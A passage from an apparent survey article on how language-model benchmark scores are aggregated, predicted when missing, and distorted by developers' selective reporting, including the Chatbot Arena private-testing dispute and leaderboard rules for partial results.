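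Another weakness, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the models have answered the same questions.

### Sharing weight among similar benchmarks

Lin and Lin address that weakness with a method called Balance of Benchmarks. It also fits one S-shaped curve per benchmark, but it gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of others. A language model turns each description into a vector, and the distance d between two vectors gives a similarity k between 0 and 1. The weight of benchmark i is

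1 / Σ_j k(d_ij), where k(d) = e^(−d²/2h²).

The sum includes the benchmark itself, and h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as similar. A benchmark with no near neighbours has a weight of about 1. Five identical listings have a weight of 1/5 each, so together they count as one benchmark. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 have a weight of 0.67 each, or 1.33 together. Lin and Lin set h so low that the rule mainly affects near-identical listings and doesn't balance broad subjects such as mathematics and coding.

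To test the rule, they added four copies of one benchmark to WildScores, their table of developers' scores, and measured how far the 354 model configurations moved in the ranking. They repeated this for eight benchmarks. Configurations moved an average of 5.9 places with standardized averaging, which rescales each benchmark to the same mean and spread before averaging. The average was 1.9 places for curves with equal weights and 0.6 for Balance of Benchmarks. Some configurations still moved far, one by 44 places.

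The advantage disappeared when few models had scores on the copies:

| Share of the benchmark's models with scores on the copies | Average movement, equal weights | Average movement, one fixed weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.68 places | 0.76 places |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 |

The cause is the fixed weight. Suppose a table has one mathematics benchmark with a weight of 1 and five listings of one coding benchmark with a weight of 1/5 each. For a model that reports all six, coding and mathematics count equally. For a model that reports only mathematics and one coding listing, coding makes up just a sixth of the total weight. The two models are then ranked on different mixtures of skills, which the weighting was meant to prevent.

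This worry is realistic because similar benchmarks in WildScores often have scores for different models. For 66 of the 148 benchmarks, at most a quarter of the configurations scored on the benchmark also had a score on the most similar one.

Lin and Lin therefore calculate the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it reports. The second model's coding listing then has no near neighbours and gets its full weight back. When 25% of models had scores on the copies, the average movement fell to 0.15 places, and the new rule did better than equal weights in all 88 arrangements of copies they tried. But they devised it after seeing the fixed weights fail, and tested it mostly on exact copies.

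One more natural test used third-party re-runs of 13 benchmarks, whose results appeared in the table beside the developers' own scores. Including the re-runs raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1% with equal weights, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% with the per-model rule.

A stable ranking could still be a poor guide to unseen results. Lin and Lin therefore hid whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and compared that order with the models' order on each hidden benchmark. The average Spearman correlations were:

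| Method | Models with at least three scores on a core suite | Models with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized averaging | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Curves, equal weights | 0.840 | 0.799 |
| Balance of Benchmarks, fixed weights | 0.839 | 0.802 |
| A straight line per benchmark | 0.849 | 0.815 |

Sharing weight among similar benchmarks made almost no difference to prediction, so its benefit is protection against duplicates. Among models with more core scores, standardized averaging did only slightly worse than the curves. It corrects the worst fault of a plain average, but when only strong models report a hard benchmark, it treats a middling result there as ordinary, even though that result is impressive.

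The experiment also bears on complete-case analysis. When Lin and Lin used only the core suite of ten benchmarks, the correlations for Balance of Benchmarks fell to 0.804 and 0.765, so the additional, patchy results contained useful information. The gain from the additional results was smaller and no longer statistically significant after they removed the 38 benchmarks they had flagged as inconsistently run.

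### Two numbers per model

BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, drops the assumption that a single number describes a model. It belongs to a family called matrix completion, which film-recommendation services use to predict how a viewer would rate a film from other viewers' ratings. BenchPress works in four steps:

1. Convert each percentage s to ln(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100.
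2. Rescale each benchmark's results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Fit the known results with the equation below.
4. Use the equation to fill the empty cells, and convert the results back to percentages.

The equation for model m and benchmark b is

x_mb = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u_m1·v_b1 + u_m2·v_b2.

The offsets allow for generally strong models and generally easy benchmarks. Each model also has two numbers, u, and each benchmark has two matching numbers, v. The last two terms use these numbers to allow for models that do unusually well or badly on certain kinds of benchmark.

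The researchers chose two factors because two gave the best predictions of hidden scores. In the completed table, the first factor tracked general capability, and the second separated benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web research and competition mathematics. They also note that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in the table's complete blocks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a block of six models can't have more than five factors and a block of four benchmarks can't have more than four.

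In the main test, the researchers hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from everything else. Over about 20,000 predictions, the median error was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions missed by more than that. They then checked how often the predicted scores put two models in the right order on the same benchmark. Every pair had at least one hidden score:

| True gap between the two models | Pairs in the right order | Pairs tested |
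|---|---|---|
| Any gap | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% | 561,283 |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% | 454,090 |

The widely quoted 92.1% applies only to pairs of models whose actual scores differ by at least five points, and someone looking at predictions doesn't know which pairs those are. Subtracting the last row from the first suggests that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of the closer pairs correctly, little better than chance. This estimate is rough because the percentages are medians over benchmarks.

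A second experiment simulated the release of a new model. For each of 27 models, the researchers fitted BenchPress only to older models, revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the others. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The improvement comes partly from the scoring, which counts revealed results as predictions with no error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest of the 15 real ones. The same scoring also understates the error in another result, a median of 3.9 points from five well-chosen benchmarks. The researchers also chose those five using the same table they tested on, and they warn against treating the list as permanent.

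The reliability of BenchPress varied about fortyfold between models. Predictions were better for models with many known scores and at least one similar model in the table, and for benchmarks with many scores and a closely related benchmark. They were also better when the table included recent models. A separate estimator used factors like these and the disagreement between several prediction methods to identify the safest predictions. The median error was 1.8 points for the 20% it rated safest and 3.1 for the top 60%. An evaluator could therefore fill in only the safer cells.

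The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 to predict hidden scores from the results of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points, almost the same as BenchPress's, when they concealed the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 points when they showed the names. GPT-5.5 may have memorized some of the published scores, so its advantage might disappear for unpublished results.

More elaborate methods have had mixed results. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that their network did better than a standard regression method on two collections of benchmark scores, including BenchPress's, and worse on two others.

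### Predicting from answers to different questions

All the methods so far reduce a benchmark to one score per model. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* also uses the text of the models' answers, and its method works even if no two models answered the same question.

The method turns every question and every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. To compare two models, it takes each answer from the first with each answer from the second and measures how similar they are. It then averages these similarities, giving more weight to pairs of answers to similar questions:

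A = Σ k_Q · k_R / Σ k_Q.

Here k_Q is the similarity of the two questions and k_R is the similarity of the two answers. Suppose one model explained how to divide 84 by 7 and another explained how to divide 96 by 8. A method that requires identical questions would ignore this pair, but this one gives it almost full weight.

The method uses these comparisons to place the models on a map with eight dimensions, where models that answer alike are close together. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark by combining the scores of the five nearest models that have a score on that benchmark. The model does not need to have answered any questions from the benchmark.

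The researchers tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from a public archive of evaluation results. When predicting a model's scores, they excluded all other models from the same developer, which makes the task harder. The average errors for tasks where the model had no answers at all were:

| Collection and known results | Matrix completion | From answers | Both combined |
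|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 93 models | 10.5 points | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| HELM, 10 models | 13.9 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| HELM, 10 models and fewer known tasks | 20.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Archive, 45 models | 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Archive, 10 models | 10.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Answers helped most when there were few other models or scores to learn from. On the full HELM set, the combined method's advantage over matrix completion was not statistically significant. These are average errors from different tables, so they aren't comparable with BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points.

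The method also helps when a model has answered only a few of the benchmark's questions. With one answer per task on HELM, the ordinary score was off by 29 points on average, while the prediction from answers, which relies on resemblance to other models, was off by 14. With eight answers per task, the ordinary score was off by 9 points, the prediction by 11, and a weighted average of the two by 7.

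A model could write like a stronger one but be wrong more often, for instance if its developer trained it on the stronger model's answers. The method compares only the text, so it might predict too high a score for such a model. It also needs the answers themselves, and most large public leaderboards publish only scores. In the archive, the models had answered nearly identical sets of items on 26 of 33 tasks. Missing benchmarks were a far more common problem, and 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common.

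### What hidden scores cannot test

All these experiments hide known scores, so a test on BenchPress's table can measure errors only in the filled cells. The great majority of cells are empty, and BenchPress's accuracy there depends on whether the unknown results follow the same pattern as the known ones.

Errors are likely to be larger for cells that were empty from the start than for scores hidden in a test. Well-known models and benchmarks supply a disproportionate share of the known scores, so a hidden score tends to have many related results in the table. An originally empty cell is more likely to belong to an obscure benchmark or a model with few closely related models. Hiding half of a model's scores makes the test harder, since a method filling in the real table could use all of them, but the hidden scores still come disproportionately from well-known models and benchmarks.

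Lin and Lin tested how the location of gaps affects predictions. Without regard to the scores, they copied the pattern of empty cells from WildScores onto a nearly complete table of results from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. The curves then predicted hidden results less well, with both equal weights and fixed similarity weights. The layout of real gaps can therefore reduce accuracy even if nobody has concealed a bad result.

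The problem is worse if a score is missing because of its value. Suppose B's developer ran the hard benchmark, got 20% and didn't publish the score, while the curve predicts 34%. Other models with B's score on the easy benchmark may well have published results near 34%, and a researcher who hides those results will find that the curve predicts them accurately. Hiding more of them would make the method look more reliable without revealing anything about B.

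Nearly complete tables avoid part of this difficulty. All 93 HELM models had results on all 18 tasks, so randomly hidden results are representative of the whole table. But such experiments create gaps at random, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* acknowledges that real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and the expected performance. A more demanding test would be to predict scores that are actually missing, then run a random selection of those evaluations and compare the results with the predictions.

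### A predicted score or an empty cell

The best argument for predicting missing scores is that readers fill the gaps anyway. Someone who averages only the available scores is in effect assuming that B would score 88% on the hard benchmark, and 34% is a much more sensible guess. If the cell is left empty, worst-case bounds put B's average between 44% and 94%, too wide a range to help much in judging whether A is better. Predictions also take little compute, so they can help a developer decide which expensive tests to run first.

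However, a predicted score adds no new observation of the model. It is an estimate of what a model with B's other results would usually get, so it leaves out the unusual strengths and weaknesses that a benchmark might reveal. BenchPress says that running a benchmark can show where a model fails and whether it has seen the test before. A developer whose model does unexpectedly well on the hard benchmark would have good reason to object if a table showed 34%.

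Whether a predicted score can rank two models depends on how far apart their scores are. If A has 45% and the prediction for B is 10%, an error of ordinary size wouldn't change the order. If the prediction is 43%, BenchPress hasn't been accurate enough to give much reason to prefer either model. Printing 43% next to A's measured 45% would suggest too much precision, so a predicted score needs to be labeled as a prediction and shown with a range of likely values. BenchPress can supply 90% ranges, although these are also based on its errors in predicting known scores.

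Safety results are particularly ill-suited to prediction. The benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five least closely tied to the general capability factor, out of 133 in BenchPress's table, so knowing that a model is good at mathematics and coding helps relatively little in predicting its score there. Predictions with a median error of about five points also could not distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%. And a safety test that nobody has run could reveal a kind of failure that no other column in the table measures.

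## Selective reporting: tests of whether it happens and what it does to rankings

A developer that runs ten evaluations and publishes the best six produces the same table as one that ran only those six. Researchers can measure how far this kind of selection could move a model up a ranking by taking complete results and choosing from them as a selective developer might. Finding out whether developers actually do this requires evidence about results they did not publish. The evidence that selection can change rankings is strong, but there is much less evidence about what developers actually do, and the best-known study of it is disputed.

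### The best of several tries

A developer can report selectively without leaving out any benchmark. Near the end of training, it usually has several candidate versions of a model. It can test them all and publish only the highest score. If the versions are equally good, their scores differ only by chance, so the published score is the one that benefited most from chance.

The expected advantage is the standard error of one score multiplied by a number that depends on how many versions took the test. That number is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The last two columns apply it to a test of 100 items on which every version has a true accuracy of 70%:

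| Versions tested | Expected advantage of the best, in standard errors | In points, if each version gets its own items | In points, if all get the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 10.3 | 6.5 |

The last column again assumes a correlation of 0.6 between results on the same items, which multiplies the advantage by √(1 − 0.6). Larger tests reduce the bias. With 5,000 items, the best of ten versions would score only about one point too high, even if each version were tested on different items.

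An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for a developer testing several versions and reporting only the best score. A 95% interval for a single version lies entirely above its true accuracy about 2.5% of the time. For the highest-scoring of ten independently tested versions, this happens about 22% of the time. If a rival developer tests a single, equally good model under the same conditions, the highest-scoring of the ten has a 10 in 11 chance of beating it.

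The versions usually differ in quality, so part of the advantage is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and each measurement has a standard error of 4. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of ten should score about 7.7 points above the average version. Of this lead, 9/25 (2.8 points) is real and 16/25 (4.9 points) is luck. If the developer tested the winner again on new items, it should expect a lead of only 2.8 points.

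### Searching for a favourable set of benchmarks

Choosing which benchmarks to report can have a larger effect, because models and methods have real strengths that a well-chosen set will bring out. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method for classifying sequences of measurements, which throws away the first quarter of each sequence. The method beat the baseline on all twenty datasets selected for reporting, but it was a bad idea on the archive as a whole. The paper notes that an outsider has essentially no way to know whether a researcher chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

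In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on subsets of 13 datasets to see how many methods could benefit from selective reporting. With four datasets, the number they say most studies report, six of the methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. Recent deep learning methods were more sensitive to the choice of datasets than classical ones.

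A method counts towards the 46% if it ranks first on even one of the 715 possible sets of four datasets chosen from 13. The figure is therefore little help in estimating how often an innocent choice of datasets would mislead. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, which is a more useful result for that purpose.

A study from September 2026 gives rates for both kinds of choice. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn to control robots and simulated bodies from recorded behaviour. On the full set of 57 datasets, an algorithm called ACT came first. The researchers then drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes, and counted how often another algorithm won on both of their summary measures:

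| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets the rate was about 10%. The 8,000 subsets searched also included one with 12 datasets that put ACT clearly first, one with 10 that did the same for Decision Transformer, and one with 12 that did so for an algorithm called BCQ. These subsets are not suspiciously small, since the original Decision Transformer paper used 12 combinations of environment and dataset for its tests of this kind.

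Someone who wanted any algorithm other than ACT to win would need about four random draws of 10 or 12 datasets each. Getting a particular algorithm to win may take more draws, but knowing its strengths would shorten the search. Omi and colleagues found that Decision Transformer led on recordings made by imitation-trained programs, while BCQ led on recordings made by scripted controllers. A developer acting in good faith could therefore pick a set that favors its algorithm, by choosing the tasks it had designed the algorithm for.

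The same numbers make selective reporting hard to detect. If nearly a quarter of random 12-dataset subsets have a different winner from the full suite, an unexpected winner on 12 datasets is weak evidence that someone chose those datasets to get that result.

Readers who have every benchmark score can at least check how fragile a lead is. Oh (2026), in *Position*, measures this with the breakdown point, the smallest share of a suite's benchmarks that would have to be removed for the top model to lose its lead. Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one of ten benchmarks and trails by half a point on each of the other nine. A leads by 0.75 points on average, but removing that one benchmark puts B ahead, so the breakdown point is 10%.

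Oh compared pairs of models from the top 20 of ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the pairs, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks: a breakdown point above 20%, wins on more than 60% of the tasks, and an average lead of more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap across tasks. Because failing any one check was enough to count, the result doesn't mean that a few omissions could reverse half the comparisons. On a test of 57 school and professional subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where developers have the most to gain from a small change.

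### Hiding scores according to their value

The searches above give every model the same benchmarks. In public score tables the gaps differ from model to model, and Lin and Lin tested what happens when the gaps depend on the scores. They used the nearly complete BIG-bench table, with 30 model configurations, and kept only part of the results for each task. A score's chance of being kept depended on the weight

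e^(βz),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average for that task. With β = 0, the choice is random. With β = 2, a score one standard deviation above average has 7.4 times the weight of an average score, and negative values of β favour low scores. The number of scores kept per task was the same for every β, so only the pattern of the gaps changed.

Lin and Lin then ranked the models with Balance of Benchmarks and compared the result with the ranking from the full data. The average number of places a model moved was:

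| Scores kept | Low scores strongly favoured (β = −2) | Low favoured (β = −1) | Random | High favoured (β = 1) | High strongly favoured (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.6 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Shuffling 30 models at random would move each by about 10 places on average, so a move of 5.0 to 6.6 places is a serious distortion. The bottom row is more worrying for score tables that look fairly full, because when high scores were strongly favoured, losing a quarter of the results moved the models almost as far as losing three quarters at random.

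Selective hiding also made the remaining scores worse at predicting the order of the models on tasks left out of the fit. With 25% of the scores kept, the average rank correlation fell from 0.17 under random hiding to 0.11 when high scores were strongly favoured and 0.07 when low scores were. Giving every benchmark equal weight led to similar losses, so the more sophisticated weighting did not reduce them.

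This experiment only roughly imitates a selective developer. It compares each score with other models' scores on the same task, so strong models keep most of their results and weak models keep only a few favorable ones. A developer of a strong model would more likely drop the few benchmarks on which the model trailed its rivals, which might distort the ranking more or less than the simulated rule did. Lin and Lin also chose the amount of selection rather than estimating it from real reports.

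### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed evidence about developers' behaviour comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 17 points higher should win about 52%.

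*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some developers had been testing many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena under false names, with no obligation to publish the ratings. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They say they became interested when one of those models seemed to appear in fewer contests than it should.

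*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted the private versions in about 5,800 contests collected between January and March 2025. It found 27 from Meta, all in the month before the company released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Amazon also had many, the small startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Adding the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43. The abstract of the paper's later conference version keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider".

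Singh and colleagues then simulated the advantage of picking the best of several versions, using a family of models with an average rating of 1,200. They report two incompatible results, a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in a summary of their findings and about 50 points for twenty versions in their description of the simulation. By the multipliers in the earlier table, the measured ratings would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 points to produce the second. The gain depends almost entirely on this assumed spread, so neither number measures what happened on the Arena.

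Their field experiment is more informative. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, and two different versions of a larger one that were both candidates for release:

| Models submitted | Ratings | Gap | Other models ranked between them | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1069 and 1052 | 17 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1097 and 1059 | 38 | 9 | 2.2 |

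The last column treats the published intervals as 95% intervals. One would expect a gap of 1.1 standard errors between two identical models, yet it was enough to move a model past four others. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so a developer that submitted ten identical copies and kept the best could expect to gain about 17 points by luck alone.

The 38-point gap is more likely to reflect a real difference between the two versions. But this is only one pair, and the researchers describe its two ratings as the highest and lowest obtained, so the gap may overstate the usual difference.

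Private testing also helps developers by giving them the questions that people ask their models. When Singh and colleagues went from one private version to three, the share of Arena questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. A developer could therefore improve its rating without selective reporting and without making its model much better in general.

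The study also found gaps that the Arena itself had created. The platform listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired, but it had quietly stopped or nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243. Bradley–Terry ratings can link models that never faced each other through shared opponents. The ratings become less reliable when retirements break those links, or when older and newer models face different kinds of questions.

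### The operators' reply

Arena, which operates the platform, disputed much of this. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. By Arena's count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. If so, the differences in how many versions developers tested may be due more to how many they chose to submit than to favouritism. Whoever tests the most versions still has a statistical advantage.

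The reply points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their ratings was within the expected noise. That is true, but it isn't an objection to the best-of-several argument, which is that developers benefit from this noise when they select the highest of several ratings.

Arena has a better argument about the size of the gain. It objected that the spread in the original simulation was arbitrary, and estimated the real gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions would be rated about 14 points too high. Arena is also right that this bias shrinks towards zero as new voters judge the released model.

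However, new votes don't remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences between versions. If the standard deviation is 27 points for measured ratings, as the 50-point simulation implies, and 11 points for the noise, about 42 of those 50 points would remain. The operators regard this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That argument is reasonable for somebody choosing between released models, because the winning version is the one that Arena voters prefer. But the comparison is less fair as evidence of which developer builds better models if one picked from 27 versions and another submitted its only candidate. The comparison also fails for users if the version on the leaderboard differs from the one they can buy, and Singh and colleagues say the platform didn't guarantee a match.

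In its reply, Arena announced policy changes that it described as preliminary plans. It would state explicitly that all developers may test several versions, and would mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until the released model had received another 2,000 votes. Previously, Arena published a score once the model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing.

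The new label would help readers, but it would not apply to a developer that tested exactly ten versions. If ten identical versions received 2,000 votes each, the highest-rated one would be rated about 12 points too high. Another 2,000 votes for that version would halve this error if the rating pools old and new votes, and remove it if only the new votes count. Singh and colleagues want a stricter rule, under which the platform would publish every private result and limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. The best of three identical versions has an expected advantage of 0.85 standard errors, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

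It is well established that developers tested many private versions, but neither side has published those versions' ratings, so it is not established that developers released the highest-rated one. Meta may have chosen among its 27 versions mainly by other tests, or by cost and speed. In that case, the reasons for leaving out the Arena ratings would have had little to do with their values.

### Benchmarks that labs publicize and benchmarks they don't

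Ho and colleagues looked for signs of selection across ordinary benchmarks. They reasoned that if developers train their models for the benchmarks they publicize, or report only flattering results, models should seem more capable on those benchmarks than on others. They used their linking method to estimate each model's capability from each of two separate groups of benchmarks, then compared the estimates.

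The researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight major labs had ever publicly reported a score on it. These benchmarks tend to be older and easier, so they used only those created in 2024 or later. That left nine optimized-for benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. From the benchmarks that were not optimized-for, they chose the ten with scores for the most models.

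The benchmark that fixes the scale, called the anchor, has to be in both groups, which makes the difference between them harder to see. Ho and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each benchmark as the anchor and averaged the results.

Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the publicized benchmarks than on the others. The researchers describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, or two months, but at their estimate of 0.55 units a year for the leading models, it is about two and a half months. To test whether chance could explain the gap, they randomly split the benchmarks into two groups 100 times for each anchor and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant.

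A test with little power could produce a result like this, and Ho and colleagues don't report how large an effect theirs could detect. Judging from the average p-value, and assuming the gaps from random splits follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is roughly 0.10 units for a two-sided test or 0.16 for a one-sided test. The true gap would then have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

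The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, and GPT-5 was 0.14 ahead of o3. A bias too small for this test to detect reliably could therefore reorder the whole top ten if it helped some developers and not others. If it helped them all equally, the ranking would not change.

The design has a more basic limitation as a test for withheld scores. The data came from Epoch AI, which had run at least three of the nine publicized benchmarks itself. If a developer hid a bad result on one of those, Epoch's score for the model would still be in the data, so hiding the result would not affect the estimate. The design also counts a benchmark as publicized for every developer once one has reported it, although selective omission depends on which developers report it and which don't. The test is better suited to detecting whether developers train for well-known benchmarks.

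### What would settle it

The Arena study and the capability test hardly overlap, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. The Arena study counts unpublished versions of models on a leaderboard based on human votes, while the capability test compares groups of benchmarks using a single average over many developers. Extensive private testing on the Arena is compatible with a gap of 0.12 units, no gap, or a gap twice as large. The Arena study is better evidence that selection has been possible on a large scale. Neither directly tests the more common worry that developers leave poor benchmark scores out of their announcements.

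Arena could answer part of the question from its own records, which show the rating of every private version and which one each developer released. It could publish how each released version's rating compared with those of the developer's other private versions, with developers' names removed if necessary. This would show whether developers usually released their highest-rated version and how far it was ahead of the others.

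For benchmark scores, we lack evidence of what developers intended to report. A developer could provide it by publishing a list of its planned evaluations before seeing any results, including the edition and settings of each benchmark and the number of model versions it would test. Readers could then check the final announcement for planned tests with no score, and outsiders could run those tests to see whether the results were unusually bad. A developer could still cheat by running the tests first and writing the list afterwards. This is harder when an outside group holds the questions, because that group knows when the first run took place.

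Outsiders can also investigate past releases without the developers' help. Artificial Analysis has tested many models on 13 of the benchmarks in Lin and Lin's collection of developers' scores. The developers had published their own scores for 824 of these combinations of model and benchmark, but not for many others. A researcher could predict each of Artificial Analysis's scores from the model's other results, then check whether models fall further below the prediction where the developer published nothing.

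Because Artificial Analysis uses its own harness for both groups, differences between harnesses would largely cancel out. Suppose the predictions are typically off by 10 points, as in the linking experiments, and the 200 scores that developers never reported are on average 3 points worse than expected. The gap between the two groups would then be nearly four standard errors. The real test would be less sensitive, because errors for the same model or benchmark are related. The researcher would also have to leave out benchmarks that didn't exist when a model was released. A clear shortfall would still not prove that anyone hid a result, since a developer may skip a test it expects to do badly on. Skipping a test for that reason is also selective omission under the definition used here, and it biases the ranking in the same direction.

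## Rules for reporting partial results, and how far they are followed

Leaderboard operators have to decide how to handle missing results, usually without knowing why they are missing. The main options are to leave the model out of the ranking, count the missing results as failures, show the score with the number of items it is based on, or estimate the missing results from the known ones.

An entry in Raschka's online gallery of language models, which copies scores from Artificial Analysis, can illustrate how much the choice matters. Mistral Large 4 has 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability, and its total of 26.0 is the average. Suppose the science score, its lowest, were missing:

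| Treatment of the missing science score | Total |
|---|---|
| Leave the model out | none |
| Count the score as zero | 22.8 |
| Average the other three categories | 30.4 |
| Give worst-case bounds | 22.8 to 47.8 |

Averaging only the remaining scores would add more than four points to the total of a model that had not improved. Raschka marks a category "N/A" if any of its inputs is missing but keeps a reported zero as a zero, so readers can tell an untested model from one that failed everything.

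### Who gains from each rule

*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, 2026), a benchmark of 551 document-search tasks, applies the strictest rule. It ranks a model only if the model has a result on every task the reader has chosen to display. A model missing only some Thai results would be left out of the overall ranking but included if the reader selected only Japanese tasks.

This rule removes the usual benefit of hiding a bad score, because a model with a missing score loses its place in the ranking. But it also excludes models whose scores are missing by accident. If one run in a thousand failed at random, 42% of models would miss at least one of the 551 tasks. Tateno avoided the problem by getting results for all 55 models on every task. On a leaderboard that relies on submissions, the rule would favour developers who can afford to run every task.

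Tateno was equally strict when comparing HAKARI-Bench's rankings with those of larger benchmarks, and left out models whose results on a larger benchmark were complete only if one combined runs made under different settings. The three comparisons covered 24, 18 and 19 models.

Counting gaps as failures also discourages leaving results out, and it favours models that reliably give answers the grader can read. Epoch AI, for example, gives no points for badly formatted answers. On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, three small open models scored 13% to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. These scores are fair for a user whose software needs that format, but poor estimates of how much science the models know. The rule is harder to defend when the evaluator's server caused the gap.

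In a safety test, the cautious choice is to count an ungraded answer as harmful. Refusals need different treatment, because declining a harmful request is usually the right answer in a safety test but scores nothing in a test of ability. Artificial Analysis shows safety blocks separately from successes in its Cyber Index chart, so readers can see whether a model scored low because it could not do the task or because a safeguard stopped it.

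The least demanding rule is to report how many items each score covers. Epoch AI states that its SWE-bench Verified scores cover 484 of the 500 tasks, and Scale Labs lists text-only models separately on Humanity's Last Exam. When every model is tested on the same items, as in Epoch's case, the ranking is fair for those items. When models are tested on different items, the rule favours whichever model was not tested on the hardest ones, because most readers will sort by the percentage and ignore the count.

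The Epoch Capabilities Index is an example of estimation in use today. Its current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, still fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark but now reports a 90% credible interval, a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or far too hard for them. The index sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

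Estimation favours models that are good at many things. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its field, and acknowledges that developers may publish only their best scores. Epoch counters this selective reporting by adding its own runs and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whatever the outcome. This reduces the bias where such results exist, but the interval reflects only the scores in the data, so an unpublished bad result would not widen it.

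Epoch AI also set a minimum overlap for a study of how closely benchmarks agree, keeping only a set of benchmarks in which every pair shared at least five models. That minimum is low, since two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. It is more useful for excluding comparisons with far too few shared models than for making the remaining ones precise.

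### Repeats and intervals on two leaderboards

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the number of questions, repeats and weights for the nine evaluations in version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. It runs most of the small tests three or five times and the large ones once. The last column below estimates the standard error for similar tasks, using Miller's example of a model whose chances of solving the tasks range evenly from 0 to 1:

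| Evaluation | Tasks or questions | Runs of each | Share of the index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 5 | 10% | 5.4 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 10% | 4.6 |
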